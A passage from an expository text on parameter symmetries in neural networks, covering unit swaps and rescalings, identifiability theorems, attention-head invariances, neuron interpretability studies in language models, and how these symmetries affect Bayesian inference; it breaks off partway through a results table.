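Unit $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and an outgoing weight $a_j$, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Without $\sigma$, the output would depend only on products of incoming and outgoing weights, and any invertible matrix could mix the hidden units without changing it, as in a recommender system. The nonlinearity leaves a much smaller set of symmetries.

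### Swaps, sign flips and rescalings

Reordering the hidden units only reorders the terms of the sum, so the output stays the same for any $\sigma$. Other symmetries depend on the choice of $\sigma$. For the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and for ReLU,

$$a \tanh(z) = (-a)\tanh(-z), \qquad a \max(0, z) = \frac{a}{s}\,\max(0, sz) \quad \text{for } s > 0.$$

We can reverse the signs of all the weights and the bias of a tanh unit without changing the network's output. We can also multiply the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit by a positive number $s$ and divide its outgoing weight by $s$. Ten tanh units have $10! \times 2^{10} = 3{,}715{,}891{,}200$ equivalent settings, and a posterior over the weights has that many copies of each peak. A network with two such layers has the square of that number, about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$. Ten ReLU units have $10!$ orderings, each with ten scales that can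 vary continuously.

Rescaling makes the size of a single weight hard to interpret. A ReLU unit with incoming weights $(3, -1)$, no bias and an outgoing weight of 2 makes the same contribution to the next layer as one with incoming weights $(0.03, -0.01)$, no bias and an outgoing weight of 200. Ranking units by the size of their incoming weights would still put the first far above the second. Rescaling does not change the ratio of the two incoming weights, or the length of the incoming weight vector times the size of the outgoing weight, which is about 6.3 for both units.

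In *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, Terin (2026) checked the scaling symmetry on a trained network with 20 ReLU units. Over 200 random rescalings, the average change in the output never exceeded $1.2 \times 10^{-17}$, which is rounding error. A natural way to remove this freedom, or "fix the gauge", is to give each unit incoming and outgoing weights of equal length. Terin penalized the imbalance between these lengths during training and found that training stayed stable at a learning rate of 0.02, where ordinary training became unstable for some random starts.

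Like other penalties applied during fitting, this one can change the function the network learns. A weak penalty barely changed the validation error (0.516 against 0.517), but a strong one raised it to 0.63.

### When the copies are the only equivalent networks

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that some tanh networks have no equivalents besides the copies just counted. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and one output, and requires the network to be minimal, which means that no network with fewer units computes the same function. A network is minimal if it meets three conditions:

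- No unit has an outgoing weight of zero.
- No unit has incoming weights that are all zero.
- No two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

Any other network of the same size that gives the same output for every possible input is then one of the $h! \times 2^h$ copies. A finite data set may not determine the function everywhere, so parameter settings outside these copies can fit the data equally well.

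In 1993 An Mei Chen, Haw-minn Lu and Robert Hecht-Nielsen studied transformations of the whole weight space for tanh networks with any number of hidden layers. They proved that every analytic transformation that preserves the output at every weight setting is a combination of swaps and sign flips. Analytic transformations are smooth enough to equal their own Taylor series near every point, which excludes a transformation that exchanges two particular settings and leaves all others fixed. The theorem doesn't rule out extra equivalents for particular networks, such as ones with a hidden unit that doesn't affect the output.

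Useless and duplicate hidden units create additional equivalent parameter settings. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. If two units have identical incoming weights and biases, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so the data can't determine each weight separately, as with the two unknowns in the thermometer model.

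Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, list further uniqueness results for sigmoid and some polynomial activations. For ReLU they describe the general question as an open problem with only partial answers. One complication is that

$$\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z,$$

so reversing the direction of a ReLU unit changes the output only by a linear function. If we reverse several units at once, these linear changes can cancel. For example,

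$$\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) + \max(0, -x_1 - x_2) = \max(0, -x_1) + \max(0, -x_2) + \max(0, x_1 + x_2).$$

At $(1, 2)$ both sides equal 3. Each side is a three-unit network with no redundant units, but no swap or positive rescaling turns one into the other. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists these group reversals among the symmetries of networks with one hidden layer.

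### Mixing the coordinates inside an attention head

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have ordinary hidden units in some layers and attention heads in others. An attention head computes how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the others. If the rows of $X$ are the token vectors, the head multiplies them by a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, and calculates the scores

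$$(XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top = X\,W_Q W_K^\top X^\top.$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. Zhao and colleagues point out that replacing $W_Q$ by $W_Q M^{-1}$ and $W_K$ by $W_K M^\top$ leaves the scores unchanged for any invertible $M$, because

$$W_Q M^{-1}\,(W_K M^\top)^\top = W_Q M^{-1} M\, W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

With 64 coordinates per query, $M$ has 4,096 free entries in each head. A single coordinate of a query or key therefore has no meaning of its own, but the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ is invariant. The value and output matrices also enter as a product, so they have a similar freedom. Reordering whole heads, together with their output weights, also leaves the layer's output unchanged.

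Many recent models rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. $M$ must then commute with these rotations, which normally reduces its number of free entries from 4,096 to 64.

### One function, many internal geometries

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by their responses to the same inputs. For every pair of inputs, they take the dot product of the two lists of hidden activations. They then correlate this table of similarities with the other system's table. Swapping units doesn't change the dot products. Theiss and colleagues studied how much the other symmetries can change them while the network's function stays the same.

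Their test case is the XOR task, which has four inputs, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. The network must output a positive number if the two signs differ and a negative number if they agree. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units from random starting points, and 296 of them reached a loss below $10^{-12}$. After accounting for swaps and rescalings, they found six types of solution, in two families of three. Networks in one family depend only on the difference $d = x_2 - x_1$, and networks in the other depend only on the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$. Rescaled to give round numbers, one network from each family is

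$$f = 2\max(0, d) - \max(0, d + 2) + 1, \qquad g = \max(0, s + 2) - 2\max(0, s) - 1.$$

Both output 1 when the signs differ and −1 when they agree, but they are different functions, since at $(0, 0)$ the first gives −1 and the second gives 1.

Now add a third unit, $3\max(0, s + 2)$, to the first network and give it an outgoing weight of zero. The output stays the same for every input, but the dot products change:

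| Pair of inputs | $f$ | $g$ | $f$ with the unused unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 80 |

The correlation between the columns for $f$ and $g$ is −0.03. The network in the last column computes exactly $f$, but its column has a correlation of only 0.08 with the column for $f$ and 0.99 with the column for $g$, a different function. A similarity score, whether high or low, is therefore not evidence of whether two networks perform the same computation.

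Theiss and colleagues prove that every symmetry in their catalogue affects the hidden activations through three operations or their inverses:

- **Addition** brings in new units whose combined effect on the output is zero, or is cancelled elsewhere in the network.
- **Duplication** replaces a unit by several copies that share its outgoing weight.
- **Scaling** multiplies a unit's activations by a constant, which the outgoing weight cancels.

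They use this result to split the table of dot products into two parts. A ReLU network's function bends along certain lines or planes, and each bend needs at least one unit. The contributions of these units form the essential part of the table, and the contributions of units the function doesn't need form the auxiliary part. Scaling and duplication can give every contribution any positive weight, so a single auxiliary unit can dominate the table, as in the example.

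A wider network has room for more auxiliary units, so the range of possible similarity scores grows with width, up to a limit. The limit depends on the test inputs and the system used for comparison, but not on the function. If none of the $P$ test inputs is a weighted average of the others (negative weights allowed), the correlation with any reference table can come arbitrarily close to 1 or to −1. The full range is available once the network has $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ more units than the minimum, or 1,224 more for 50 images.

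These proofs show that such networks exist, but not that training tends to produce the extreme cases. Ordinary training did produce both XOR families, but those networks compute different functions. The results also cover only networks with one hidden layer, and deeper networks may have further symmetries.

### When small weights select one geometry

Theiss and colleagues also show that choosing the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases can make the geometry unique. This rule removes the unused unit in the example, because that unit adds to the sum but contributes nothing to the output. For each remaining unit, let $\bar w$ contain the incoming weights and the bias. The sum is smallest when $\bar w$ and the outgoing weights $a$ have equal length, a balance like the one between the separate penalties on users and films. The geometry then reflects the computation,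 because each unit's contribution to the table of dot products is weighted in proportion to $\|a\|\,\|\bar w\|$, which measures how sharply the unit bends the function.

For a ReLU network, the rule gives a unique geometry under two conditions. First, the units that produce the bends must also be able to produce the linear part of the function without auxiliary units. Second, the matrices formed by multiplying each bend's outgoing weights by $\bar w^\top$ must be linearly independent. All six XOR solutions meet both conditions, and their selected geometries stay the same at every larger width.

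The two three-unit networks from the ReLU identity above fail the second condition because their three matrices add up to zero. Both networks have the same minimum sum of squares after rescaling, but the dot product between the responses to $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ is 1 in one network and 1.41 in the other.

Minimising the sum of squared activations and outgoing weights instead can also select a unique geometry, under slightly different conditions. This problem may have no solution if a necessary unit outputs zero on all the test inputs, since its outgoing weight can then shrink towards zero without increasing the squared activations. Training with weight decay balances the size of the weights against the fit, so in practice it may only approximate the theoretical solution.

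### Does the nonlinearity single out the neurons?

Many researchers try to understand a network by asking what each unit responds to. Shalizi (2023), in *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, gives a reason to distrust this. Suppose unit 37 responds to one particular grandmother's face. If networks have something like the rotation symmetry of factor analysis, then in some equivalent networks no single unit responds to that face. It would then be an accident of the random starting weights that one unit represents it. Shalizi suspected that such a symmetry exists but did not prove it.

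Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, come down on the other side. They calculated which linear changes before a nonlinearity can be undone by linear changes after it. An invertible matrix $A$ qualifies if some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z)$ for every $z$. They speculate that, for ReLU networks, the answer may justify studying single neurons instead of arbitrary mixtures of them. For ReLU, a short argument shows which matrices qualify:

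1. If every entry of $z$ is negative or zero, then $\sigma(z) = 0$, so $\sigma(Az)$ must also be 0.
2. $A$ therefore turns every such vector into another one with no positive entries, which requires all the entries of $A$ to be at least zero.
3. The same reasoning applies to $A^{-1}$, because $\sigma(A^{-1}z) = B^{-1}\sigma(z)$.
4. The only matrices with no negative entries whose inverses also have none are permutations combined with positive rescalings.

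So a ReLU layer doesn't have the rotation symmetry that factor analysis has. Shalizi wrote that the speculation about interpretation sounded "exactly backwards", but added that the findings warranted a rethink.

The results of Theiss and colleagues favour Godfrey's side for exact equivalence. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, every unit of a minimal version reappears in all the equivalent networks, possibly duplicated or with its sign flipped. In a ReLU network, every bend in the function keeps at least one unit, although that unit may face the opposite way. If unit 37 is necessary for the function, we can renumber it or add useless units to the layer, but we can't remove it by rotating the layer.

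This protection comes from applying $\sigma$ to each coordinate separately. Zhao and colleagues describe radial networks, in which the nonlinearity rescales the whole activation vector according to its length. These networks are nonlinear but still have the full rotation symmetry, so their individual units have no special status.

Shalizi's point about luck still holds if we compare networks that solve the same task instead of networks that compute exactly the same function. In the XOR experiment, units that respond to $x_2 - x_1$ appeared in only one of the two families, and the random starting weights determined which family a network ended up in. A special set of axes also need not be meaningful, because a neuron could be the only unit that produces a certain bend and still respond to a mix of unrelated things.

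### What neurons in language models contribute

Interpretability researchers found neurons that responded to several unrelated things, a pattern called polysemanticity, and long thought such neurons were common. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped focusing on neurons and instead studied features extracted from the activations by a second model, a sparse autoencoder.

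In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this was largely a mistake. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or the negative activations of a neuron) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to neurons that expand to detect neighbouring features during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

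Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately suits the symmetries of Qwen and Llama models. In these models, each neuron multiplies a nonlinear gate by a linear term $u^\top x$, scales an output vector $v$ by the product, and adds the result to the token's representation. Replacing $u$ by $cu$ and $v$ by $v/c$ leaves the model's output unchanged for any non-zero $c$. A negative $c$ swaps which pole is positive, so that label is arbitrary, but the pair of poles stays the same.

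The percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

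inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, so an explanation of one prediction has to cover more neurons in a larger model.

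The scaling symmetry affects tests like these, which rank neurons by strength. A neuron's raw activation changes with $c$, so a ranking based on raw activations partly reflects the arbitrary choice of $c$. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector removes this dependence.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a research programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a prompt about password-cracking software and to an unrelated one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's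 output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. Adding a neuron's output vector steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

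Readable neurons fit Godfrey's speculation, but showing that neurons are special also requires comparing them with other ways of dividing up a layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made one such comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. All these studies examine models after training, so they don't show whether a second training run would produce the same neurons.

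### Matching neurons across training runs

Two training runs that learn the same features will usually assign them to different hidden units, because nothing in an ordinary network ties a feature to a particular unit. This causes problems when merging two networks by averaging their weights. For example, the network $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ computes $|x|$, and swapping its two units doesn't change the output. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes the incoming weights zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

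The remedy is to align the networks before averaging. Activation matching, for example, feeds both networks the same inputs, correlates every unit in one with every unit in the other, and finds the pairing with the highest total correlation. This is an assignment problem, like the one for relabelling clusters. Researchers then check the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. If it stays low, the networks can be merged.

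Another approach is to remove the permutation symmetry from the architecture, so that the units are distinguishable before training starts. One method holds constant a random subset of each unit's incoming weights. Derek Lim and colleagues proved in 2024 that this removes the exact symmetry if no two units have the same subset. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) shows that the units may still fail to match across runs.

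A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose that two quantities $u$ and $v$ determine all four inputs of a layer, which are $(u, \varepsilon u, v, \varepsilon v)$. Unit 1 receives only the first and last inputs, and unit 2 receives only the middle two. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, unit 1 needs a weight 100 times larger to respond to $v$ as strongly as to $u$, and the reverse holds for unit 2. Training that favours small weights will then tend to make unit 1 respond to $u$ and unit 2 to $v$ in every run. If $\varepsilon = 1$, both units can respond to either quantity with weights of the same size. The architecture has no exact permutation symmetry in either case, but with $\varepsilon = 1$ the two units are interchangeable on the inputs that occur. Real images resemble the second case when a unit can recover a missing pixel from neighbouring pixels.

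Bürgin and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Holding the chosen weights at zero removed the exact symmetry but did little to help merging, and accuracy on the digits still dropped sharply between two separately trained networks. Alignment helped these networks about as much as ordinary ones. When they instead held the chosen weights at large random values, the units matched across runs, and the digit networks could be merged without alignment. This worked only partly for the photograph networks.

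Large constant weights don't help much if the data vary in few directions. With 64 units per layer and artificial data, the researchers measured how far training accuracy fell halfway between two trained networks:

| Directions in which the data vary | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 15.7 |
| 32 | 6.1 |

With only two directions, the space of possible functions is small, so some of the 64 units will be nearly interchangeable. Making the constant weights larger ties each unit more strongly to particular features from the start, which makes it less able to learn new ones. A network whose neurons match reliably from run to run may therefore do worse on tasks that need other features.

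## Bayesian neural networks: averaging over equivalent weights

Ordinary training returns one setting of a network's weights. A Bayesian neural network keeps a posterior over all the weights $w$ and averages the predictions:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\; p(w \mid D)\; dw,$$

where $D$ is the training data and $y^*$ is the unknown output for a new input $x^*$. In practice, a program draws perhaps 1,000 weight settings from the posterior, runs the network with each, and averages the outputs. If the outputs disagree, the data have not yet determined the function at that input.

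We have to average the outputs, not the weights, for the same reason that merging two networks can fail if their units are not aligned. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa et al., 2024) studies the two-weight network $\max(0, w_1x) + \max(0, w_2x)$. If the data come from $|x|$, the posterior has one peak at $(1, -1)$ and a copy at $(-1, 1)$ with the two units swapped. The average of these weights is $(0, 0)$, and with those weights the network outputs 0 for every input.

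The posterior of a realistic network has no usable formula, so programs either sample from it or approximate it by variational inference. Variational inference usually uses a mean-field normal distribution, which has a single peak and treats all the weights as independent.

### Fitting one peak to several copies

Variational inference avoids regions where the posterior has almost no probability, so a single-peaked approximation might settle on one copy. It would then understate the spread of the weights, but this would not harm the predictions, because the other copies compute the same functions.

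Gelberg and colleagues found that this fails when the copies are close together. They fitted one normal distribution to an equal mixture of two, each with standard deviation 1, and started the fit at one peak. The fitted distribution still moved to the midpoint unless the peaks were at least about 5 apart.

In one dimension, a normal distribution that covers just one of two well-separated peaks, each with standard deviation 1, has a divergence of about $\log 2 = 0.69$. If the peaks are 5 apart, a normal distribution centred midway between them with standard deviation 2.4 is better, with a divergence of 0.48. If they are 6 apart, the best midway fit has a divergence of 0.84, so covering one peak is better. In a network, the midway fit puts much of its probability on weights that fit the data badly.

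For networks with one hidden layer, they also prove that as the layer gets wider, the distance to the nearest copy shrinks relative to the length of the whole weight vector. A wide layer will contain two similar units, and swapping them changes the weights very little. But the fit depends on the distance relative to the width of a peak, which the theorem doesn't cover. If two units are nearly identical, a network halfway between the two copies is still a good one.

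Symmetry can also help. According to *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* (2025), certain exact symmetries of the posterior let an overly simple approximation recover some statistics exactly. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) develops a general framework for such results. However, the recovered statistic may not be useful. In the two-weight network, the midway fit has exactly the right posterior mean, $(0, 0)$, but a network with those weights is useless.

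### The invariance gap

Continuous symmetries cause a different failure, which gets worse as the model grows. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, isolate it in a linear model with $K$ weights:

$$y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k + \varepsilon.$$

Only the sum of the weights matters, as with the two unknowns in the thermometer model. Each weight has prior variance $K$, so the average weight, which is the model's prediction, has prior variance 1 for any $K$. In one of their examples, there are ten observations, all equal to 1, with noise variance 0.059. The formulas in the paper give these variances for the prediction:

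| Weights | True posterior | Best mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.85 |

With 1,000 weights, the approximation is nearly as uncertain as the prior, although the data determine the prediction quite precisely.

To predict precisely, a mean-field approximation must make every single weight precise. The data support this in only one direction, the sum. In the other $K - 1$ directions the true posterior is as wide as the prior, so the narrow approximation is wrong there and incurs a penalty. Kurle and colleagues call the total penalty the invariance gap. It is the divergence between the mean-field distribution and a version of it that accounts for the symmetry:

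$$\frac{K-1}{2}\left[\log\varphi + \frac{1}{\varphi} - 1\right], \qquad \varphi = 1 + \frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{likelihood variance}}.$$

The likelihood variance here is the variance of the normal distribution that stands in for each weight's likelihood. At the setting that predicts correctly, $\varphi$ is about 172, so each additional weight adds about 2.1 to the gap. The best mean-field fit can diverge from the prior by at most 171, because a better fit to these ten observations could offset no more than that. From 84 weights onwards, the gap alone exceeds this limit, so the best fit must be a wider distribution. This helps explain why the mean-field predictions of certain very wide networks revert to the prior, as Beau Coker and colleagues had proved earlier.

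If we correct the training objective for the gap, the same mean-field family predicts exactly as well as the true posterior in this model. However, the correction is hard to calculate for a network, and Kurle and colleagues did not find an efficient way to do so.

Gelberg and colleagues estimate the corresponding correction for permutations. They replace the approximation $q$ by its average over the group $G$ of all permutations of the hidden units:

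$$q^G(w) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} q(g^{-1}w).$$

This raises the training objective by the mutual information between the permutation $g$ and the permuted weights, which measures how well one could guess the permutation from the weights. The mutual information is zero if $q$ already treats all the units alike, and $\log |G|$ if the permuted copies of $q$ don't overlap. The corrected objective therefore favours an approximation that covers one of the posterior's equivalent modes over one that stretches across several. After training, the original $q$ is enough for predictions, because permuting the weights doesn't change the network's output.

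A layer of 30 units has about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ permutations, so the method estimates the correction from a few random ones. With 20 permutations, the test accuracies on handwritten digits were:

| Hidden units | Mean-field | Symmetrised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.38% | 88.41% |
| 10 | 93.22% | 93.22% |
| 20 | 94.84% | 94.91% |
| 30 | 95.43% | 95.55% |

The largest gain was 12 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. On the two-weight network, the average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.12 when the peaks were furthest apart, but the standard deviations across runs were 0.19 and 0.16.

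Sampling permutations at random may be one reason the gains are so small. Only copies that overlap affect training, and these come mostly from swapping two similar units. Only 435 of the 30! permutations of 30 units are single swaps, so 20 random permutations will almost never include one. Gelberg and colleagues suggest sampling nearby copies more often, partly because their estimate becomes noisier as the model grows.

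### A product of two weights

The smallest network with a rescaling symmetry has one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity:

$$y = abx + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, 1).$$

Only the product $ab$ matters, so $(2, 3)$, $(6, 1)$ and $(-2, -3)$ all give a slope of 6. If the average of $x^2$ is 1, the Fisher information matrix for one observation is

$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with determinant } a^2b^2 - (ab)^2 = 0.$$

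The data provide no information in the direction $(a, -b)$, which runs along the curve of constant product.

This changes how the model evidence depends on the number of observations $n$. Let $\beta$ be the true slope. The average log-likelihood per observation is $\tfrac12(ab - \beta)^2$ lower at $(a, b)$ than at the true slope. After $n$ observations, a setting fits about as well as the true slope if $ab$ is within roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of $\beta$. The evidence is roughly the best likelihood multiplied by the total prior probability of these settings.

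In a regular model with two parameters, these settings form a small ellipse that shrinks in both directions as $n$ grows. Its prior probability is proportional to $1/n$, so the log evidence contains a penalty of $\log n$. Here, for a nonzero slope, the settings form a strip along the curve $ab = \beta$ that shrinks only in width. Its prior probability is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the penalty is $\tfrac12\log n$, the same as for a model with one parameter.

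If the true slope is zero, the curve becomes two lines that cross at the origin. In the square where $a$ and $b$ both lie between −1 and 1, the region $|ab| < \epsilon$ has area $4\epsilon(1 + \log(1/\epsilon))$, and the extra logarithm reduces the penalty to $\tfrac12 \log n - \log\log n$.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers both cases. According to *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026), the log evidence is lower than the log-likelihood of a best-fitting setting by

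$$\lambda \log n - (m - 1)\log\log n,$$

apart from terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. The number $\lambda$, called the learning coefficient, depends on the shape of the set of best settings, and its multiplicity $m$ is a whole number. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. The product model has $\lambda = 1/2$, with $m = 1$ for a nonzero slope and $m = 2$ for a slope of zero.

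The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between models, always uses $d/2$. Suppose that with 1,000 observations, allowing a slope raises the best log-likelihood by 5. Under BIC, we would include the slope if we wrote it as one parameter, which adds a penalty of 3.5, but leave it out if we wrote it as $ab$, which adds 6.9, even though the two versions can make exactly the same predictions.

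Most machine-learning models have some parameter settings where the Fisher information matrix is singular, according to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). These settings can govern how the model learns even if they have zero volume in the parameter space. In a tanh network, for example, the matrix is singular wherever a hidden unit is useless or duplicates another. If a network has more units than it needs, the best settings are singular, so BIC is unreliable for choosing the number of units.

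### When a rescaled network gets different error bars

The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution at one peak of the posterior, using the curvature there. For a nonzero product, it gives the correct $\tfrac12 \log n$ penalty because the curvature grows with the data in only one direction. But *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that the approximation's results depend on which of the equivalent networks it starts from.

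Their example is $c\max(0, ax)$ with positive $a$ and $c$, which for positive inputs is the product model again. A common procedure chooses the prior precision $\rho$, the inverse of the prior variance, by maximising the approximate evidence. This gives

$$\rho = \frac{-\kappa q + \sqrt{\kappa^2q^2 + 4\kappa}}{2}, \qquad q = a^2 + c^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance. Rescaling leaves the product $ac$ alone but changes $q$. With $\kappa = 1$, the weights $(1, 1)$ give a prior precision of 0.41 and a predictive variance of 0.83 at $x = 1$. The weights $(10, 0.1)$ compute the same function but give 0.01 and 1.00. With $\kappa = 100$, the two predictive variances agree to within 0.3%, so in this model the problem matters mainly when data are scarce.

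Pal and Rai's remedy is a form of gauge fixing. They rescale every hidden unit to a standard ratio of incoming to outgoing weights before applying the approximation, so all rescaled versions of a network get the same evidence and uncertainty. The ratio is still a convention that can affect the answer, and they choose it by maximising the evidence. The uncertainty estimates also improved in their experiments, though they proved only consistency.

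### Sampling and the case for looking only at predictions

A sampler doesn't have to assume a shape for the posterior. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues sampled the product model in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) and found a posterior shaped like a butterfly, whose two wings are the solutions with opposite signs. The normal prior breaks the rescaling symmetry by favouring weights of equal size, as the separate penalties on users and films did in recommender systems.

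They also drew up to 10 million samples from networks with four hidden layers, using 10,000 independent chains. Many individual weights had nearly the same distribution as under the prior, much as they do when a mean-field approximation collapses. But the data had still shaped the samples. In larger networks that predicted well, the weights were correlated in complex ways that a mean-field approximation cannot represent.

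More data don't necessarily make such weights precise. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyses ReLU networks with more hidden units than the true function needs. A unit with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ can split into two:

$$(w, a) \;\to\; (\sqrt{c}\,w,\, \sqrt{c}\,a) \ \text{ and } \ (\sqrt{1-c}\,w,\, \sqrt{1-c}\,a), \qquad 0 \le c \le 1.$$

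The new units contribute shares $c$ and $1 - c$ of the original output, so the function stays the same. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so a normal prior does not favour any split. With five inputs, Rügamer's theory gives $c$ a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19, even with unlimited data. Simulations with up to 16,384 observations closely matched the predicted distributions. The chains moved along these ridges, but each was expected to switch between permuted copies less than once.

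Failing to switch between equivalent copies doesn't affect prediction, because averaging over all the copies gives the same result as averaging over one, as John Geweke argued for mixture models. On this view, a sampler in principle only needs to explore the different functions that fit the data. Kobialka and colleagues found that predictive quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, both for a fully connected network and for one that classified images. This is encouraging, although all the chains could have missed the same functions.

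Extra units can even make sampling easier. A chain can get stuck where every ReLU unit outputs zero, because small changes to the weights then don't change the output. If the first-layer weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all $M$ units output zero for a given positive input is $2^{-M}$, which is 1 in 4 for two units and about 1 in a million for 20.

The argument doesn't apply to methods that use the weights themselves. In continual learning, for instance, a network learns a series of tasks, and some methods protect the weights that seem important for earlier ones. Rügamer found that the variance from redundant units distorted these importance estimates and made the updates too restrictive. Correcting for this variance helped the network adapt to new tasks.

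### Trading weights against latent inputs

Looking only at predictions is safe if equivalent settings also agree on new inputs. Networks with latent noise inputs can violate this condition. They have the form

$$y_n = f(x_n, z_n; W) + \varepsilon_n, \qquad z_n \sim N(0, \sigma_z^2),$$

where $z_n$ represents an unrecorded influence on observation $n$, such as a patient's stress level on the day of treatment. For a new patient, the model draws a fresh $z$ from the prior. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that explanatory power can move between the weights and these latent inputs.

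The simplest version of their example is $f = W(x + z)$. For any nonzero $C$,

$$W(x + z) = \frac{W}{C}\,(x + \hat z), \qquad \hat z = (C - 1)x + Cz.$$

The two versions fit the training data equally well, but the second has the wrong slope, and its latent inputs contain information about $x$. The second version can still have a higher posterior probability, because smaller latent inputs are more probable under their prior. Suppose that $x^2$ averages 4, $z^2$ averages 1, and $C = 0.8$. Then $\hat z^2$ averages $0.2^2 \times 4 + 0.8^2 \times 1 = 0.8$, so the log posterior rises by about 0.1 per observation, or 100 for 1,000 observations.

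The prior on $W$ cannot prevent this, because it enters the posterior only once, however many observations there are. With fresh latent inputs, the new version's predictions are 25% too steep and the spread due to $z$ is 25% too large. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer and any bounded prior on the weights, some alternative eventually becomes more probable than the truth. In an ordinary Bayesian network, by contrast, the predictions converge to the true function under mild conditions.

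Mean-field variational inference often found solutions of this kind. Yacoby and colleagues ran it from several starting points on five simulated samples of a data set with two branches. In four of the samples, the solution with the best objective value fitted even the training data poorly, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

Their method, NCAI, starts from the weights of an ordinary trained network, with the latent inputs centred at zero. It can then add penalties if the latent inputs depend on $x$ or stop resembling their prior. The table gives average log-likelihoods on test data from five artificial data sets, where higher is better:

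| Data set | Mean-field | New starting point | With tuned penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Tail | −1.87 | −1.48 | −1.43 |
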